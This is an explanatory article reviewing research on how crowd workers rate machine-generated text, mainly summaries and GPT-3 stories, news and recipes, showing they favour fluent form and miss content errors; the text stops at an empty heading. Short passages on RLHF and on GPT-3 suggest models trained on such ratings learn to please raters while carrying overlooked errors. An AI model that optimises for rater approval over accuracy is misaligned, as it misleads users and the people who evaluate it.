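# How crowd raters judge generated text by its form and miss errors of content

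## How people are asked to judge generated text

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that develops software to write text, such as summaries, translations, news stories, answers to questions and chatbot replies. Researchers usually ask people to judge whether one version of a system writes better than another. Many of these judges are crowd workers, whom researchers hire through an online marketplace for short paid tasks, usually without training them. Several studies since about 2010 have found that crowd workers rely on the surface form of a text (its grammar, spelling, style, tone and layout) and often miss content errors, which are statements that are false, contradictory, irrelevant, illogical or unsupported.

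### Why people do the rating

Software can also score text in seconds, at almost no cost. The two most popular automatic scores, BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and short word sequences that a generated text shares with a human-written reference text for the same task. Suppose the reference reads "The trial enrolled 340 patients and found no benefit." The sentence "The trial enrolled 340 patients and found a benefit" matches eight of the nine words but reports the opposite result. "The treatment did not help the 340 people who took part" is correct but shares only "the" and "340" with the reference.

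The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) surveys twenty years of criticism of evaluation methods. In one study it reviews, Kryscinski and colleagues had crowd workers score summaries of news articles on two measures of content and two of language. ROUGE did not correlate significantly with the scores for either content or language. Crowd ratings may be a poor standard for testing a metric, given what the later studies found about them, but the correlations stayed about as low when Fabbri and colleagues extended the work with expert judgements.

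Instead of just counting words, some newer automatic scores convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure the distance between the two lists. Others have a second language model grade the text. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that the first method can rate two sentences as similar even when a "not" in one of them gives them opposite meanings. Grading by language model agrees with human judgement better than the older scores do, but the correlations are still low to moderate and vary widely between methods, and the grader may reward a factually wrong answer for its polish and length.

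Researchers still treat human judgement as the standard. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) cites a count in which 20 of 26 text-generation papers at a leading 2018 conference included a human evaluation. Developers also check automatic scores against human ratings, so the scores can miss the same kinds of errors that raters do.

### A paragraph with two errors

Here is an invented paragraph of sixty words, of the kind a language model might write for a travel site:

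> Lake Baikal, in southern Siberia, is the deepest lake in the world, reaching 1,342 metres at its lowest point. A ferry carries visitors to Olkhon, its largest island, every day of the year. Most travellers come in summer, when the water is clear and the beaches are warm. In winter the ferry stops, and drivers cross on the ice instead.

Its surface form is fine. The grammar holds, the tone suits the genre, and one quick reading is enough to establish both.

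The contradiction is that the ferry runs every day of the year but stops in winter. A rater can catch it from the text alone, but has to remember the second sentence when reading the fourth and compare the two. The sentence in between makes that a little harder, and each statement makes sense on its own.

The depth is wrong. Baikal reaches about 1,642 metres, but rereading the paragraph will not reveal the mistake, because 1,342 is a believable depth for a very deep lake. A rater who does not already know the depth has to suspect the figure before looking it up, and nothing in the paragraph makes it more suspicious than the lake's location, the claim that it is the world's deepest, or Olkhon's rank among its islands. To verify the paragraph, a rater must check all of these, and will spend most of the effort confirming true statements.

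What counts as an error also depends on what the rater checks against. A text is faithful if it says only what its source document supports, and factual if its statements are true of the world, whatever the source says. If a guidebook misprinted a depth of 1,642 metres as 1,342, a summary that repeated the misprint would give a faithful but false figure. If the guidebook gave no depth and the summary supplied the correct one, the figure would be true but unfaithful. A rater who sees only the summary cannot judge its faithfulness, and can judge its factuality only where they already know the facts.

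### The questions raters answer

Researchers most often ask raters for a Likert rating, a score on a short ordered scale, typically 1 to 5. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey that found Likert scales in 82 of 147 studies, or 56%. Raters may score overall quality or one broad criterion such as coherence. In both cases the rating is holistic, meaning that the rater gives the whole text one number and does not record what they noticed in it.

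Raters' judgments depend largely on how the question is worded. Translation researchers have long asked separately about fluency and adequacy. Fluency covers grammar, spelling, word choice and style, and a rater can judge it without seeing the source. Adequacy is how much of the source's meaning survives in the output. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) used both measures, with six college students scoring each sentence from 1 to 4 for fluency and from 1 to 4 for how much of a reference text's meaning it kept. The Baikal paragraph would rightly earn top marks for fluency. A question about "quality" is less clear, because the rater has to decide whether getting the lake's depth right counts.

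In a preference judgement, a rater chooses the best of two or more texts. Celikyilmaz and colleagues report that raters sometimes agree more when they compare texts than when they score them one at a time. But comparison gives only relative quality, so if two versions of the Baikal paragraph both had the depth wrong, one of them would still win. Some researchers also ask how much better the winner is, while others show a longer set and ask only for the best and the worst, which is less work than ranking all of them.

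In the "human or machine?" format, which derives from Alan Turing's test of 1950, the rater reads a text and guesses whether a person or a program wrote it. With an even mix of the two, a success rate near 50% means that raters cannot tell them apart. The format measures how closely generated text resembles human writing. People also get the depths of lakes wrong, so neither error in the Baikal paragraph shows who wrote it.

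In error marking, the rater highlights an error span, a stretch of text with something wrong in it, and usually adds an error type and a reason. For example, a rater might highlight "1,342 metres" and label it a false figure. The record shows where the error is, so someone else can check it. Error marking also requires the rater to look for errors, which a five-point scale does not.

### What checking costs and what crowd work pays

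Careful checking is slow and expensive. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a 2021 competition on the accuracy of generated text in which an annotator took 20 to 30 minutes to check a 300-word text, at a cost of about US$30. At that rate, checking the sixty words on Lake Baikal would take four to six minutes and cost about six dollars. Annotators using the competition's protocol had high agreement with one another and caught kinds of error that automatic scores could not detect.

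Crowd marketplaces developed around much smaller jobs than judging generated text. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, which most of the older studies and many recent ones used, a "requester" posted a batch of tasks at a fixed price each, workers chose which to do, and the requester approved or rejected their work. Amazon closed the site on 30 September 2026, after 21 years. Researchers also recruit through Prolific, Appen and the freelance marketplace Upwork. *Frankentext* (2025), a study of machine-assembled fiction, used three Upwork annotators to judge 30 stories individually and three to compare 20 pairs of stories.

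Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 2,676 workers performing 3.8 million tasks. Median earnings were about $2 an hour, and only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25 an hour. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted far more of the work. Workers also lost time searching for tasks, abandoning them partway, and doing work that requesters rejected.

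A fixed price per task rewards speed. Take a rating task that pays ten cents. A worker who skims the text and clicks a score in twenty seconds earns at a rate of $18 an hour, and one who spends five minutes checking each claim earns $1.20. Unless the requester has planted texts with known errors, the two submissions look alike, and the careful one may even look odd if it gives a 2 to a paragraph that everybody else gave a 5. This needn't involve any bad faith on the worker's part; the instructions may say nothing about checking facts. Nor would better pay solve everything, since a well-paid rater without the source document still has no way to see that a summary departs from it. (Some workers had stopped doing the reading themselves. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 finding that up to 46% were using AI to complete their jobs.)

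Crowd workers are numerous and cheap to hire, and they come from more places than people recruited near a single university. They can also give an ordinary reader's opinion, which is useful for a product aimed at the general public. For other texts, researchers use expert raters, who have relevant training or long experience. Celikyilmaz and colleagues give the example of sentences in which one scientific paper cites another. Judging whether the citation is apt requires understanding both papers, so the researchers in that case used specialists in the field.

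### Counting hits and misses

Precision and recall measure how well raters mark individual errors. Precision is the share of marked errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that raters marked. Suppose a text contains ten errors and a rater marks five passages, four of which are real errors. Precision is 4/5, or 0.8, and recall is 4/10, or 0.4. Most of this rater's marks are correct, but the rater misses six of the ten errors.

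Raters seem to miss many unusual errors, though the ones they mark are usually real. For rare error types such as bad arithmetic, *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou et al., 2021), which introduced the Scarecrow error-marking scheme, recommends treating each annotator as precise but low in recall, and pooling the marks of several. If ten raters each have a one-in-five chance of spotting a given error, and they work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This gain depends on their independence, because if all ten skip the arithmetic when the prose around it reads well, the extra raters add nothing. Pooling also collects every false alarm, so precision falls somewhat as recall rises.

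Both fractions require a trusted list of the real errors, which most generated text lacks. Researchers therefore often report inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which raters give the same text the same label, because they can compute it from the ratings alone. Raw percentages of agreement are misleading because some agreement occurs by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two people who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

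Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. The formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement that the raters showed and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, illustrates it with two raters, Meg and Owen, and ten items. Suppose the items are texts, and a rater labels a text 1 if it contains a false statement and 0 if it does not. Meg gives a 1 to texts 2 and 9, Owen gives a 1 to texts 1, 2, 3 and 6, and all their other labels are 0.

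The two raters differ on texts 1, 3, 6 and 9, so D_o is 4/10, or 0.4. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random without replacement from all twenty, fourteen 0s and six 1s, differ. That is (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095, so the raters did barely better than chance even though they agreed on six texts out of ten. For scores on a scale, the formula can weight disagreements by their size. One common version squares the gap, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

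Measured agreement also depends on the unit of comparison. Two raters who both notice the Baikal contradiction may highlight different halves of it, and would then count as disagreeing in a word-by-word comparison. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) reports an alpha of only 0.37 over individual word pieces, but 0.81 for incorrect facts when whole systems are compared. Its annotators largely agreed about which systems made more factual errors, though they differed about exactly where the errors were.

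High agreement does not prove that the raters are right. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If two raters who know their grammar score a hundred travel paragraphs purely on grammar, alpha will be close to 1, but factual errors, such as a wrong depth, will not affect the scores. Low agreement is also ambiguous, since it can reflect carelessness, vague instructions or differences in taste.

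### Judging the text or judging its use

Every format described so far belongs to intrinsic evaluation, in which people rate the text itself. Extrinsic evaluation measures what happens when people use the text. Celikyilmaz and colleagues describe a project that generated personalised letters urging smokers to quit and counted how many recipients did, and another that counted the mistakes people made while following generated instructions. Counting those mistakes can reveal a wrong step in the instructions even if no reader would have noticed it on the page.

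Asking evaluators to correct a text for use is similar to extrinsic evaluation. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) had five evaluators edit notes of 57 medical consultations, which produced 1,425 corrected notes, and recorded the editing time and each incorrect statement and omission. The study found the results more detailed and easier to interpret than ratings on a scale, but the evaluators agreed with each other less. Extrinsic studies are expensive and hard to run, and most researchers don't do them. The study of letters to smokers, for example, had to recruit smokers and wait to see who quit. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2015 count in which about 75% of published systems relied on intrinsic evaluation, and their own informal look at later papers suggested 90% or more.

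### From rating to training signal

Developers also use ratings as training data. They fit a scoring model to human judgements until it predicts what a rater would say. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this scoring model is called the reward model, and the language model is trained to raise the score it gives. An error that raters routinely overlook therefore lowers that score little, if at all.

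## Summaries scored by crowd workers and by experts

Summaries are convenient for testing crowd ratings because a rater can check one against its source article without outside knowledge, and each is short enough that researchers can pay several people to score it.

### Language and content in one overall score

In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) had crowd workers repeat part of the official evaluation from a 2009 Text Analysis Conference competition. Each system wrote 100-word summaries of sets of ten news articles, on 44 topics such as the newsreader Peter Jennings's lung cancer. One of eight official assessors scored each summary from 1 to 10 for overall quality and again for linguistic quality.

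Gillick and Liu picked eight systems from across the range of official scores and offered Mechanical Turk workers seven cents to score a summary. Two workers scored each summary, making 704 tasks. The average worker completed just over five, so roughly 140 people took part, and the evaluation cost $55. Workers read two expert-written reference summaries instead of the ten articles. Gillick and Liu also added a content score to encourage workers to separate content from readability. They rejected nearly 30% of the submissions because the workers had finished in under 25 seconds, typically giving a 10 in every category. Offering ten cents led to more rejections than offering seven.

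The two groups gave the eight systems these average scores:

| System | Overall: experts | Overall: crowd | Language: experts | Language: crowd | Content: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 | 7.03 | 5.64 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| B | 4.84 | 6.78 | 5.27 | 6.97 | 6.78 |
| C | 4.50 | 6.51 | 4.93 | 6.85 | 6.49 |
| D | 4.20 | 6.15 | 4.09 | 6.59 | 6.50 |
| E | 3.91 | 6.19 | 4.70 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| F | 3.64 | 7.06 | 6.70 | 7.78 | 6.56 |
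| G | 3.57 | 5.82 | 3.43 | 6.33 | 6.28 |
| H | 3.20 | 5.75 | 5.23 | 6.06 | 5.62 |

System F copies the opening sentences of the most recent article until it reaches 100 words. The sentences read well because a journalist wrote them, but the summary uses nothing from the other nine articles. Both groups gave F their highest score for language, but the experts placed it sixth overall, while the crowd workers placed it first, just ahead of A.

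Gillick and Liu report no correlations, but the averages are enough to calculate them. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no such relation.

| Scores compared | All eight systems | Without F |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall and language scores | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Crowd's overall and language scores | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Crowd's and experts' overall scores | 0.66 | 0.98 |
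| Crowd's and experts' language scores | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The crowd workers' overall scores followed their language scores almost exactly, whereas the experts' overall scores were only weakly related to their language scores. Gillick and Liu conclude that the workers were better at judging language than content and confused the two.

With only eight systems, a single one can change a correlation a great deal, and F does. On the other seven, the averaged crowd scores reproduce the experts' overall ranking except that D and E are swapped. The workers misjudged F, the one system whose language was far better than its content. F also accounts for much of their apparent skill at judging language, since the correlation with the experts' language scores drops to 0.50 without it. Form alone doesn't explain the scores for system H, whose language the experts ranked fourth but which the crowd put last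 in all three categories. The workers seem to have formed one general impression of each summary and used it for all three scores, and very polished prose could dominate that impression.

Individual crowd scores were also noisy. Two workers who scored the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average for overall quality. The identity of the worker explained 44% of the variation in those scores, and the system that wrote the summary explained only 5%. For the official assessors, the figures were 28% and 13%. But when the same assessor scored two identical summaries, the overall scores matched only slightly more than half the time.

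### Four questions and one impression

The 2010 workers never saw the source articles, which might explain why they struggled with content. In *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues gave crowd workers and experts the same instructions and the same 100 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, each with summaries from 16 models. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on fluency, faithfulness (called consistency in the paper), coherence (whether the sentences built into an organised whole) and relevance (whether the summary picked out the important information). The crowd workers had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks and earned about $12 an hour. The experts had all written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis.

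Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for each summary and found almost no correlation between the crowd's averages and the experts'. Two summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard, whom a tourist filmed slipping on a manhole cover, show how the groups differed. One was accurate and well written. The experts gave it 5.0 on every measure, while the crowd's averages ranged from 3.4 to 3.8. The other said that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, but the crowd gave it 3.4, only 0.4 below its score for the accurate summary.

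The third summary had its facts right but repeated itself, ending one sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. The crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2, so they penalised the obvious repetition less than the experts did and also marked down correct facts. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that crowd workers did not distinguish enough between the four criteria and let their overall view of the summary affect each score. The 2010 scores show the same pattern, although here the crowd's overall view was not especially sensitive to the quality of the language.

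A correlation near zero probably overstates the disagreement somewhat. The experts gave 12 of the 17 systems listed in the results an average above 4.8 for consistency, and scores that vary so little are unlikely to correlate strongly with any others. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports agreement on the same ratings for each criterion, using Krippendorff's alpha, and still finds that experts agreed more with one another than with crowd workers. Agreement among experts was highest on consistency, at 0.798, and lowest on relevance, at 0.398, while agreement between experts and crowd workers never rose above 0.247. The experts' high agreement on consistency suggests that whether an article supports a statement is not simply a matter of taste.

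*BayesJudge* (2026) uses the SummEval ratings to predict the scores of a rater its model has not seen. Using only the other human raters' scores, it predicted crowd workers' scores correctly 68.9% of the time and experts' scores 43.7% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the five crowd workers outnumber the three experts. Scores from language models alone predicted the experts' scores better, at 59.5%, and combining them with the human scores raised this to 65.3%.

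*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) found a similar split in machine translation, where professional translators who marked errors ranked systems quite differently from crowd workers.

### Scores with and without the article

Crowd workers who have the article might make little use of it. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* while building RoSE, a large collection of human judgements of summaries. Mechanical Turk workers scored 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5. In one version of the task, they did not get the article and had to imagine that the text summarised a longer news story, then score how good it was. In the other, workers from the same pool had the article and scored how well the summary captured its key points.

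Crowd workers' scores ranked the systems in nearly the same order with and without the article. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.926 between the two conditions after averaging each system's scores. The correlation was lower, at 0.526, across different summaries of the same article, so having the article did change some individual scores. Workers agreed with one another less when they had the article, with an alpha of 0.22 compared with 0.35 without it.

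Systems that wrote longer summaries scored higher in both versions. The correlation between a system's average summary length and its scores was 0.833 when workers had no article and 0.875 when they had one. A preference for length could be reasonable, since a longer summary has room for more of the key points. The researchers needed a separate measure of content to check whether the longer summaries contained more of them.

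For that they broke each human-written reference summary into single facts, which took about 150 hours, and asked crowd workers whether each fact appeared in a system's summary. If a summary contains *m* of the reference's *n* facts, its basic score is *m*/*n*. When the summary is longer than the reference, a penalty applies:

score = (*m*/*n*) × e^((1 − L)/2)

L is the length of the summary divided by the length of the reference. A summary that contains six of ten facts but is 50% longer than the reference scores 0.6 × e^(−0.25), or about 0.47.

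These fact-based scores had a correlation of −0.093 with the scores workers gave after seeing the article. In one example, a GPT-3 summary contained 33% of the reference facts, while a summary by BRIO, a smaller model trained for summarization, contained 77%. Workers who saw the article still rated GPT-3's summary higher, with an average of 4.00 against 3.33. In a larger comparison of four models, GPT-3 scored highest both without the article (3.72) and with it (3.76), although its summaries included the fewest reference facts. Its developers had trained this version partly on outputs that people rated highly, so it may have learned to write in a way that raters like.

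However, the reference summaries are a questionable standard for judging content. Many of those in this collection are bullet points run together, sometimes with links to other stories, and SummEval's experts gave them only 3.77 for relevance. A system could include few of the facts in the reference and still summarise the article well. Fact matching also doesn't penalise false additions unless they make the summary longer than the reference.

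In a small follow-up that used no reference summaries, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues analysed scores from four workers who had each scored around 20 examples. The scores each worker gave after seeing the article had a correlation of 0.404 with the same worker's scores without it, but only 0.188 with other workers' scores for the same task. A worker's own taste in summaries therefore predicted the score better than the judgement of another worker who had the same article.

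### Workers who agree and are still wrong

If careless workers are the problem, researchers could select better ones. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened 200 Mechanical Turk workers who already had approval rates of at least 99%. The workers studied definitions and examples of six criteria, explained the task in their own words, and judged three summaries. The researchers compared these judgments with their own answers. Sixty-two workers failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to skip the questions and pick particular answers. The 26 workers who made at most one mistake went on to about an hour of scoring, which 12 finished. Finding each of these 12 cost about $43.

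Eight of the 12 then completed the main test, in which they compared summaries with reference summaries and scored how much of the information in each appeared in the other. Judged by agreement alone, the selection worked well. The eight workers had an alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had not gone through the selection.

Zhang and colleagues then compared a sample of 50 answers with expert judgements and found a correlation of 0.03. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.61 to 0.65, is too wide to rule out either strong agreement or strong disagreement. Some individual answers are hard to defend, though. One reference summary was about a chief executive who rarely speaks to the press, and the candidate summary was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." The selected workers rated whether the reference contained all the information in the candidate. Their median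 score was 5, meaning complete coverage, while the experts gave it 1.

Expert agreement also depends on the question. When three researchers took the hour-long test, which asked how well summaries captured the most important information, their agreement (alpha) was 0.201. The selected workers reached 0.396 on the same summaries. These figures measure agreement within each group, so they don't show which group was right about what was important.

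### Whether better instructions explain the gap

Clearer instructions for experts cannot account for the SummEval result, since experts and crowd workers had the same written instructions. Gillick and Liu also used the official explanations of the scoring categories with only slight changes, and revised the rest of their instructions several times after hearing from workers.

But readers can interpret the same instructions differently. Someone who has written a paper on summarization knows that "consistency" is a technical term for factual agreement with the source. A crowd worker may read the definition once and fall back on the everyday meaning, by which a summary that says "camera" three times in a row does look inconsistent.

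The SummEval experts also got to revise their scores, which the crowd workers did not. The experts' alpha in the first round was 0.41, below the crowd's 0.49. They then rechecked scores that differed by more than two points, this time seeing the other experts' scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), a similar second round raised average agreement among three experienced raters from 0.70 to 0.86. The raters had to discuss large differences until their scores were within a point of each other, so some increase was guaranteed. The expert scores in these studies partly reflect this revision, and crowd workers might also improve if researchers paid them to discuss and revise their scores.

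A test with known answers is more informative because it doesn't depend on agreement between raters. For *LongEval* (2023), researchers planted errors in summaries and asked people to detect them. Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "Master's" qualification were right 62% of the time on this yes-or-no question. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, were right 90% of the time on the same test. Experience, effort and pay could all have contributed to the difference, but the definition of an error presumably did not, since both groups were given the same task.

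Changing the task seems to help more than explaining it better. When the RoSE workers checked single facts against a summary, their agreement (alpha) was about 0.75, compared with 0.22 when workers from the same pool saw the article and gave the whole summary one score. Deciding whether one fact is present depends much less on taste. But someone else has to write out the facts first, and here the researchers did that themselves.

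### Summaries by newer models

SummEval's summaries came from models published between 2017 and 2019, whose mistakes were often obvious. Newer models write better prose, so a rater who relies on a general impression has fewer cues for judging a summary.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, hired 124 Prolific workers to mark errors in short hotel descriptions that a language model had written from longer ones. Each worker also received two planted tests, one of which included a claim that a hotel in Dubai had a view across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed the tests, even though passing earned them a bonus. Specialists at the travel company trivago then reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found nothing wrong with 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a statement as false when they could not quickly find it in the longer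 description. These workers were too harsh on content, while raters in the earlier studies were usually too lenient, but the likely cause of both problems is that raters did not read the source closely.

Specialists make mistakes with newer models too. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers tried to pick out the summary by a headache specialist from a set that included summaries by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They were right in 32 of 50 attempts (64%). Only reviewers who chose correctly mentioned factual correctness or AI mistakes among their reasons. One of them thought GPT-4o's summary was perhaps more useful anyway, because it gave dosing ranges.

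The best evidence in favour of crowd workers comes from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026). Three crowd workers scored each summary, which was written by a person or by one of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They rated the GPT-5.4 and Claude summaries above the human ones for coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points, and ranked them above the models' in 66% to 90% of comparisons. By contrast, in the 2009 summaries, the system with the best language came first overall.

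Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues credit the separate questions about form and content with revealing the difference, which they argue a single overall preference would have hidden. SummEval's crowd workers also answered separate questions but gave much the same score to each, so this can't be the whole explanation. The 2026 study also monitored agreement, aiming for an alpha of at least 0.7, which may have removed some of the noise. It had no expert raters to compare with the crowd, but four automatic methods that check claims against outside sources also scored the human summaries higher, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13.

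## Untrained readers asked to tell GPT-3 text from human text

Stories and recipes, unlike summaries, have no source document to check against, so researchers sometimes ask readers only whether a person or a machine wrote them. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers this question in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. The workers could not tell GPT-3's writing from human writing, and they explained their guesses by grammar and style more often than by content.

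### Five texts for $1.25

Clark and colleagues used stories posted on Reddit, articles from 15 local American newspapers, and recipes from the web. For each genre they took 50 human texts and generated 50 more with each of two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 and its much larger successor GPT-3. They gave the models three human-written examples followed by a prompt, which was "Once upon a time" for a story, a headline and first sentence for a news article, and a title and list of ingredients for a recipe. They cut every text off shortly after its hundredth word.

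Each worker read five texts of one genre, some by people and some by one of the models, and rated each as definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine or definitely machine. After each rating, the worker had to give a reason or suggest a change. Each worker earned $1.25, a fee based on a wage of about $10 an hour, which allows seven and a half minutes for the whole task. The workers kept in the study were careful by the usual standards of the site. All were in the United States and had completed more than 1,000 tasks, with over 95% of their work approved. Clark and colleagues also rejected anyone whose explanations were vague, copied from the text or inconsistent with the rating, which removed 18.6% of participants across the whole study.

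Workers guessed correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, which is no better than chance. These figures count "possibly" and "definitely" answers together. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Each overall figure comes from 1,950 guesses, so sampling error is only about two percentage points either way.

Workers in the GPT-3 group guessed "human" 65% of the time, although GPT-3 wrote half the texts. Someone who answered "human" that often without reading the texts would be right about 65% of the human texts and 35% of GPT-3's, or about half overall. The workers did hardly any better, recognising between 34% and 37% of GPT-3's texts, depending on the genre. Their agreement with one another was also close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.00 and 0.05), so they did not consistently make the same mistakes. Yet about half of their ratings were "definitely"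 human or "definitely" machine, about the same share as in the GPT-2 group.

Readers had done better against older models. Clark and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people judged product reviews correctly 66.6% of the time, and a 2020 study in which trained raters reached 71.4% on text from a version of GPT-2. When OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on news articles in 2020, readers were right 52% of the time. These studies used different texts, raters and instructions, so better models may not explain the whole decline. Clark and colleagues' own comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 is stronger evidence, because they changed only the model.

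### The reasons workers gave

Two of the researchers labelled the reasons given in 150 explanations chosen at random from the GPT-3 group. A single explanation could get several labels. Form, which included grammar, spelling, genre and level of detail, accounted for 47% of the labels. Content, which included factual accuracy, consistency and common sense, accounted for 25%. The other 28% were for beliefs about what machines can and cannot do. Grammar, spelling or punctuation came up in 45 of the 150 explanations, and style or tone in 24.

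Workers interpreted the same features in opposite ways. One decided that a person had written a text because its grammar and punctuation were correct, adding that "No bot could write this". Another took a missing comma as a sign of a human author, since "A computer would know better." Clark and colleagues found that workers also cited formality and clarity to justify answering either human or machine.

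Many workers underestimated the models. GPT-3 wrote a story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son than at sea, and one worker thought a human must have written it because a machine wouldn't understand such a wish. Another reasoned that an article containing quotations had to be written by a person, since AI cannot interview people. But a language model can make up quotations, so they don't prove human authorship.

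Some workers did read for meaning. One objected to a recipe that said to bake a dish in the oven "on top of the stove". In a pilot study with 22 Mechanical Turk workers and 11 graduate students in language technology, the most accurate readers focused on features such as repetition and rarely mentioned style. The students were more likely to mention repetition, factual accuracy and common sense, while the workers mentioned grammar and spelling far more often.

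A guessing game with text from older models also suggests that content gave readers better clues than form. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes the game, in which players tried to find the point where a machine took over from a human writer. They picked the exact point only 23.4% of the time. Common-sense errors and irrelevant content were more reliable clues than grammatical mistakes.

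### Three short trainings

Clark and colleagues then tried to train workers without making the task much longer or more expensive. They hired 1,170 new workers to judge the GPT-3 and human texts, after one of three kinds of preparation:

- **Instructions** told workers to look for repetition and for inaccurate or contradictory statements, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
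- **Examples** gave workers three practice texts. After each guess they saw the right answer and a short explanation, such as that the story was repetitive and didn't seem to go anywhere.
- **Comparison** used the same practice texts, but showed each one next to a text from the other source with the same opening.

The trainings had these effects:

| Training | Pay | Correct overall | Stories | News | Recipes | Guessed "human" | Answered "definitely" |
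|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Instructions | $1.25 | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 63% | 49% |
| Examples | $1.75 | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparison | $2.25 | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% | 52% | 53% |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant in any single genre. Clark and colleagues used a strict significance threshold because they made many comparisons, so the nine-point gain for stories may still be real. They suggest that the gain was largest for stories because the examples corrected the belief that machines can't be creative.

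The examples changed workers' reasons much more than their accuracy. In a new sample of 150 explanations, the share of labels about content rose from 25% to 50%, while form fell from 47% to 33% and beliefs about machines from 28% to 18%. These workers may have read more closely but found few faults in texts of a hundred words. Or they may have learned which reasons to give, since the practice explanations pointed out faults such as a story that went nowhere. The training also made them more confident than their results justified, as the share of "definitely" answers rose by about 15 points, three times as much as accuracy.

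A fourth training, which asked workers to rewrite texts to sound more human, failed because most workers dropped out and the researchers had to reject more than half of the work. Clark and colleagues recommend showing workers examples when short crowd tasks are unavoidable, but would prefer evaluations that give people a reason to care about content, such as asking whether a piece of advice is helpful. The Scarecrow error-marking scheme addresses the same problem.

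### Failing to spot a machine and misjudging its text

Accuracy of 50% does not show that the workers misjudged the quality of what they read. If GPT-3's recipe is as good as the human one, even a very careful reader has to guess. Nobody had filtered the human-written Reddit stories for quality, so a worker who mistook a clumsy one for machine output may still have judged its quality correctly.

Other experiments have measured separately whether readers can recognise machine text and whether they like it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study of poetry in which readers identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time but rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that the preferences of people who were good at recognising machine text were evenly split between machine and human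 text, although these people tended to favour the machine's version when they couldn't tell which was which.

Clark and colleagues did not report how many of the texts contained content errors, so nobody can work out what share the workers overlooked. This is the study's main gap on the question of whether crowd workers miss such errors. The excerpts were short and probably contained few errors that workers could find. If a story's hero dies and later comes home for dinner, an excerpt that ends before his return contains no contradiction. A news article about a small-town council meeting might be wholly invented, and a worker in another state would have no practical way of knowing.

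The explanations are more direct evidence of what workers paid attention to, but they have weaknesses too. Only workers who chose "definitely human-written" had to say why. The rest had to say what they would change to make the text seem more human-like, and it is easier to suggest a change in punctuation than a change in plot. The researchers also counted level of detail as form, although a worker who asks for more examples and explanations is arguably commenting on content. Both choices may have inflated the share of reasons about form. People also do not always know why they made a judgement, so they may have thought of their written reasons afterwards.

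### Mistaken cues in online profiles

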